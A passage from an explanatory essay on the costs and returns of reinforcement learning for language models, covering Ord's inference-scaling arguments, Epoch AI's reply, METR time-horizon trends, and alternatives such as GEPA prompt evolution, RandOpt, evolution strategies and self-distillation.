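| Computation becomes ten times cheaper just after training | 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 714,000 |
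| The trained model's answers are 30 times as long | 1,000,000 | −14 | never |

Sampling can give the user a shorter wait than training, even when training takes less computation in total. A developer with enough hardware can generate 16 answers in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest answer and then the scorer. A model writes each answer one token at a time, so doubling an answer's length roughly doubles the wait.

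### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

The last row of the table is plausible. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from letting them write much more. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he assumed it was trained from. He plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the length of its answers and read off its accuracy at the older model's length. The difference in accuracy between the two models at that length is the direct benefit of RL, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

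| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL. They measured RL's direct benefit using the reasoning model with its thinking switched off, but its answers were still twice as long as the older model's.

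Ord's split is useful for seeing who pays, because the larger part of the gain costs money on every query, but it is less useful for explaining what caused the gain. RL taught the model to use those extra tokens productively, and Ord did not test what the older model could do with the same budget, for example by voting among 30 answers.

### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, Ord concluded that raising accuracy with more RL takes far more computation than raising it with longer answers. His main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One panel plots accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, the computation used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic, and Ord reads each as covering a factor of about 100.

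Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference and from about 33% to 66% with more RL. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 per tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A gain that takes 100 times more inference would therefore take 10,000 times more RL, and one that takes 3 times more inference would take about 10 times more RL.

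The 10,000-fold figure is sensitive to rounding. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A second chart, from the launch of OpenAI's o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same 60-point rise. The two estimates are fairly close, although both charts come from one company and cover one competition.

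Ord accepts that RL was an efficient use of computation at first because models had been trained with so little of it. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL run used only 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, and brought the same benefit as tripling the length of every answer. By the break-even formula, the extra RL saves computation overall once serving the new model has taken more than 4.5% as much computation as pre-training (0.09 divided by a saving of 2).

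Further increases in RL take much more compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase adds nine times the pre-training compute, so serving the model has to use 4.5 times as much compute as pre-training before the increase is worthwhile. For the next tenfold increase, serving would have to use 45 times as much. A very popular model might justify the first increase but hardly the second. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". If SemiAnalysis's estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their compute are right, both companies used well over as much compute for RL as for pre-training in 2026.

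Ord also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take a million times more RL compute. This estimate is less certain, because it combines his own ratio with separate estimates that a 100-fold increase in pre-training improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference.

### One bit per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that the returns are poor because RL gives a model very little to learn from. In pre-training, the model learns something from every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a trained model can already guess much of it, which leaves about 3 bits to learn.

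With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only one thing from a whole answer. If the chance of passing is p, the average information in the result is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model's chance of passing is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 1 bit on average, compared with about 30,000 bits from the same number of tokens in pre-training. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about three million to one.

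Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit in pre-training. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of an RL run's gain by changing 4% of the tokens, which also suggests that a few well-placed choices can matter a great deal.

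A more serious difficulty is that low efficiency does not by itself produce a lower slope. Suppose accuracy rises by s points for every tenfold increase in computation, and RL wastes all but a ten-thousandth of it. Then

accuracy = a + s × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4s) + s × log₁₀ C

The waste lowers the whole line by 4s points, but each further tenfold increase in computation still adds s points. The slope halves only if the waste grows during training, so that 100 times the computation yields only 10 times the useful information. This would happen if answers became 10 times as long over that increase, since the developer could then generate only 10 times as many. Ord does expect RL to move to longer tasks, so it may be possible to repair the argument, but OpenAI's charts don't show how answer length changed during training.

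Ord suspects that the small amount of information RL provides limits how broadly a model learns more than how deeply. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games, although training on one game usually hindered learning another. The weak transfer that Hu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found is consistent with this, but their narrow training data may be a simpler explanation.

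### Where the returns to RL flatten

Khatri and colleagues offer much better data on a smaller scale. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor) on RL runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's success on those every 100 steps. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

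R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of computation, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 8,000, 57.6% after 16,000 and 59.4% after 32,000. The first doubling adds 12 points and the last adds less than 2.

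The formula also separates the two effects in the objection to Ord. Wasting a fixed fraction of the computation raises C_mid, which shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic scale. Only a change in B or in the curve's total rise alters the slope.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into an RL recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve of performance against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. That is impressive because RL used to be hard to forecast, although the prediction covered only a doubling of compute.

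In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, far more than the two-point margin of error between identical runs. Allowing longer answers slowed training at first but raised the final level, as did larger batches. A larger model helped most clearly, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. By contrast, the method of scaling the advantages, which Liu and colleagues had debated, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

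Short trials can be misleading, because a method that does better early on may level off at lower performance. Once a run has levelled off, more of the same training adds little, and the developer does better to change the model, the answer length or the batch size.

These curves measure performance on problems like those in training, and performance can level off earlier on other kinds of problems. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stagnated while success on the held-out problems kept improving. ScaleRL also permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time, on the grounds that easy problems usually stay easy. But Qin and colleagues found that models lose the ability to solve some problems they had mastered, which an average success rate would not reveal.

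### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts part of Ord's case. For tasks that a model can already solve with more inference, using compute for inference often seems more efficient than using it for RL. Ord's comparison may even understate this advantage, since he looked mainly at longer reasoning and mostly left out methods such as best-of-n.

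However, according to the article, the figure of 10,000 is poorly supported because it rests on a few points read from charts without numbers on their axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and later recipes are probably better. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope would cut the factor from 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference.

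This shows that the estimate is fragile, but it doesn't provide a better one. With a B of about 2, which Khatri and colleagues measured for ScaleRL, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the computation. The curve then flattens at a success rate of about 61%. Ord's charts show a gentler rise over several orders of magnitude, and his second chart joins two generations of models. A developer can't use a steep climb within one run to predict the gain from the next 10,000-fold increase in computation.

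Epoch AI's stronger reply on cost is that the same result quickly becomes cheaper to reach. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Benchmarks may overstate this trend, because small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

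The formula also gives no break-even point for tasks that sampling cannot solve, however much computation it uses. Epoch AI argues that RL has made many such tasks solvable, especially long software projects, though largely by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. A developer who needs those abilities therefore has to spend computation on both the training and the longer outputs.

### Has progress slowed down?

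Ord ended his essay by suggesting that AI developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Progress since then has been faster than before, at least on software tasks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model would have a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes.

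Greenblatt (August 2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for horizons at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He noted that large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. At these rates, horizons grew about 3-fold a year historically and 6.5-fold in 2025, and are now growing 10-fold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

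METR's time horizon trend is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible kind of error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

This is evidence against a general slowdown, but it is weak evidence about the returns to RL compute. METR compares finished models, which differ in size, pre-training data, RL recipe and tools as well as in the amount of RL. It also checks that each model has enough tokens to work with, so a rising horizon includes whatever models gain from working for longer, and Ord expected that kind of progress to continue.

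The tasks also suit RL unusually well. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. METR's results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

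AI systems may also be speeding up the research that produces their successors. In a November study of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, but had no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

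RL could also explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have sped up later because large-scale RL arrived there later. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't rule out help from AI, which was also growing in late 2025.

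To measure RL's share, a developer would have to train one base model with different amounts of RL and test every version with the same token budget. Anthropic gave METR internal data on its RL and its training compute, but the published study leaves out many of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

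## Other ways to optimise a model

With a pass-or-fail reward, RL gives the model at most one bit of information from each answer, even if a failed program also produced an error message identifying the faulty line. In prompt evolution, a language model reads such messages and uses them to rewrite the instructions. Some other methods add random noise to copies of the weights and keep the copies that score best, while others train a model to answer as it would after seeing a worked example. All of these could replace RL for some purposes, but there is less evidence about their effects on other tasks than about RL's.

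### Rewriting the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves a system's prompts and leaves the weights alone. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs training problems, a scoring program and preferably some written feedback, such as compiler errors. It works in a loop:

1. Score the starting prompt on a set of validation problems.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of those found so far and run it on a few training problems.
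3. Show a language model the prompt, the system's full output, the scores and the feedback, and have it diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same few problems, add it to the pool and score it on the validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best validation average.

If the search always picked the best prompt so far, it could get stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation problem, unless another prompt does at least as well on every problem and better on some. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves only problem 1. GEPA drops C, then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, in proportion to the number of problems on which each leads. B has a poor average but may contain an instruction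 that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3 8B. Each GRPO run used 24,000 rollouts.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
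| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. On IFBench, GEPA's best prompt scored 38.61% after 678 rollouts, while GRPO scored 35.88% after 24,000, about 35 times as many. But GRPO's score there was slightly lower than the original model's with its original prompt. The results on HotpotQA and HoVer are much more convincing. The systems for these tasks search several times in a row, and GEPA's prompt for the second HotpotQA search explains how to look for what the first one missed. GRPO won only on AIME, by about two problems out of 30. Still, it makes sense that instructions would help less with hard mathematics than with a procedure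 the model had misunderstood.

The GRPO runs were also small. Samyani and Jozdien's run sampled more than twice as many answers, and the longest run by Khatri and colleagues sampled over 200 times as many. There is therefore a strong case for GEPA when the developer can run only a few rollouts or cannot change the weights, but the comparison doesn't show how well RL would do with a larger budget.

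A prompt optimised for one model can also be used on another, which is generally not possible with weight updates. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2%.

### Prompts that fit only their training tasks

A prompt can make a model much worse, but a developer can undo the damage by removing it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for a harmful prompt and found one, containing irrelevant trivia, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

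*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether ordinary evolved prompts help with new tasks. The agent used GPT-5.5 for hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each method first optimised the agent on an initial set of tasks. The agent then attempted a larger set that included new tasks, after which the method had a second budget to optimise it on the larger set. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

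| Agent | Initial tasks | Larger set, before re-optimising | Larger set, after re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. Much of the added text was lessons named after individual tasks, including details that applied only to those tasks. Meta Harness, which edits the agent's code, instead made a general fix to how the agent detects that a command has finished, and its first round transferred well.

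There is only weak evidence that GEPA's prompt hurt performance on new tasks. Each task had two trials, and the percentages are consistent with an initial set of 12 tasks and a larger set of 22. If so, the drop from 56.8% to 54.5% is a difference of one trial out of 44. But the eight-point gain on the initial tasks did not carry over, and the content of the prompt explains why.

RELAI-VCL, the winning method, rejects any change that makes the agent fail at something it could already do. This is a sensible precaution when optimising prompts, much like reviewing mastered problems during RL. But Wang and colleagues work for RELAI.ai, which makes the method, so the size of its advantage needs an independent test.

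### Searching the weights with random noise

RandOpt, which Gan and Isola (2026) introduced in *Neural Thickets*, uses the same kind of score as RL but calculates no gradients. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on 200 training problems. The 50 best copies then answer each new question by majority vote. All the copies can run at once, so a run with 2,000 copies took only 3.2 minutes on 200 chips. That run reached 70% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

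Random guessing works here because pre-training leaves the weights at a compromise between many tasks, and there can be many nearby settings that are better for any one task. On GSM8K, none of the noisy copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 matched their original, while 64% of the copies of the 32-billion-parameter version matched or beat theirs.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a tiny network that learned to continue curves. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, noisy copies of it continued a straight line in many different ways, some better than the original. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect at continuing them, so adding noise didn't help. In an untrained network, noise made hardly any difference.

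If the original weights are a compromise, a copy that is better at one task should often be worse at others. Tests of 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, showed this pattern, and it was stronger in larger models. However, these tests covered individual copies, not votes among them. RandOpt chooses its copies separately for each task, so its benchmark scores do not measure how a vote among 50 copies chosen for mathematics would do on chemistry.

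Gan and Isola gave every method the same amount of training computation. They count 2 units per token for each weight when a model runs and another 4 for the backward pass that calculates an update. A GRPO rollout uses 8 units because the reference model also runs, while a RandOpt answer uses 2. RandOpt's million answers (5,000 copies times 200 problems) therefore use as much computation as 250,000 GRPO rollouts. With equal computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

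But RandOpt generated 50 answers to each test question, while PPO and GRPO generated one. When voting over 50 answers was also used for the models trained with PPO and GRPO, both reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. After about 20,000 queries, RandOpt's 49 extra answers per query have used as much compute as the entire search for good copies. The server also has to run 50 different sets of weights.

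Some of the improvement is also superficial. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 19.0 points by putting correct answers in the expected format and 12.3 points by correcting wrong answers. Much of GRPO's gain on this test came from formatting too.

### One good copy instead of fifty

One way to avoid running 50 models is to fine-tune the original on their answers. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the vote achieved, and took about 2% as much compute as the search. Because this is a form of SFT, a developer would have to check whether the model had forgotten how to do other tasks.

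In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (August 2026), Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues looked instead for a single copy that does well on its own. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which copy to try next. To make this manageable, they restricted the noise to combinations of 64 random directions. The table compares their search, which tried 200 copies, with the best of 1,000 RandOpt copies. Scores are percentages.

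| Model and test | Original | Best RandOpt copy | Best copy from the new search | Vote of 20 copies from the new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 |

The new search did about as well with a fifth as many copies, but a single copy was only slightly better than the original model and was worse on MATH-500. Most of the benefit came from voting. The table has no score for 20 votes from the original model, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed.

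The search also over-optimised its score on the 200 selection problems. In one GSM8K run, copies that scored 88% on those problems did no better on the test than copies that scored 80%. Adding more selection problems helped. A much better copy may exist. One run found a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, but later runs did not find it again, even when they searched the same 64 directions.

### Forgetting under evolution strategies

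Evolution strategies also test noisy copies, but they combine the results into one model and repeat. Each step is

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ_i Z_i × ε_i

N is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise in copy i, and Z_i is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's reward exceeds the average. The constant α sets the step size. With two copies, the better one has a Z of +1 and the worse one −1, so the weights move towards the better copy's noise and away from the worse copy's. The method uses far less memory than RL because it stores no gradients, and the finished model takes no more compute to run than the original.

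Researchers have directly measured forgetting with evolution strategies, and the results mostly favour GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell about 10% from its peak and was still falling long after progress on Countdown had stopped. With GRPO, the score stayed stable. The researchers tested no other skill that the model had before training.

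Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn and got more mixed results. With 100 steps per task, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction following rose from 79.7% to 81.9% with evolution strategies and fell to 78.4% with GRPO. With 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on every task when the model was trained on that task alone, but when it was trained on the tasks in sequence, it lost much of what it had learned on earlier ones.

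Nearly all the movement in the weights was random. At each step, the average of N noise vectors shifts every weight by a random amount with a variance of about α²/N. Over d weights and T steps, the squared length of the total change grows to

α² × d × T / N

With 4 billion weights, 30 copies and an α of 0.00075, the formula predicts that the total change in the weights will have a length of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 and 173.00, compared with only 1.84 for GRPO. Most of the random movement from evolution strategies must have little effect on the answers, or the model would have been ruined, but some of it does affect other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO, although such shifts varied widely between runs.

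Using more copies per step would reduce the random movement but would require more computation. For now, evolution strategies are a reasonable substitute for RL when memory is limited and the model's other abilities don't matter much. The evidence for this comes from models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and training sets of 200 examples.

### A model as its own teacher

Distillation normally requires a stronger teacher, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. Their method needs example answers, as SFT does, but no reward:

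1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question with an example answer. It calculates its own probabilities for each next token as it reads the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This training is on-policy, and in theory it is equivalent to RL in which each token's reward is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is ln 3, or +1.1. If the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −1.4. Every token gets its own feedback, so one answer per question is enough, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers.

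Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three new tasks and measured its average score on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Older benchmarks, after SFT | Older benchmarks, after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
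| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more than SFT and forgot much less. Instruction following fell by more than the average, from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training, but SFT cut it to 35.3%. The SFT runs used the settings that did best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings can prevent much of SFT's forgetting, so a well-tuned SFT run might close part of the gap.

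Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4 points higher and a 14-billion-parameter model 7 points higher. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues present it as a complement to RL, for cases where a developer has good examples but no reward.

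### Self-distillation as a replacement for RL

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) challenges RL more directly with a version of self-distillation called SDPO. When the student fails a programming problem, the teacher sees the error messages and, if there is one, a successful answer by the student to the same problem. After training on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Its average on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO, which suggests that the two methods cause similarly little forgetting.

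Both findings look weaker after a retest in October 2026. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the original experiment used the same programming problems for training and testing, and changed only the test cases. They divided the problems into separate training and test sets. After 200 steps with Qwen3-8B, GRPO had raised the model's score on new problems by 3.7 points, while SDPO had lowered it by 2.5. Two other models showed the same pattern.

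They also trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on the other four. The table gives the change in average accuracy on those four, in percentage points.

| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

On the subjects used for training, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on average (66.1% and 67.0%), but SDPO's scores on several other subjects peaked early and then declined. The original study may have missed such losses because it used general tests and shorter training.

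The direction of the updates helps explain the failure on new programming problems. Adhinarta and colleagues calculated the inner product between each method's update and the gradient of the reward on new problems, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For Qwen3-8B, this value was +0.12 with GRPO and −0.17 with SDPO, so a small step in SDPO's direction would lower that reward.

In another version, OPSD, the teacher sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem and reasons at length, while the student answers without a separate reasoning phase. Qwen3-8B's average score on three competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. But it also rose to 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution. The student had learned to reason at length, and its answers became several times longer. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*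 (2026) found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen3.

These retests do not cover the version that learns from example answers. Its Qwen2.5 models had no separate reasoning mode to copy, so OPSD's explanation cannot account for their gains. The example-based version remains a good candidate to replace SFT in models of 7 billion parameters or more. However, nobody has yet tested whether it damages neighbouring subjects as SDPO did. Where a reliable reward exists, GRPO is still the safer of the two for keeping other abilities.
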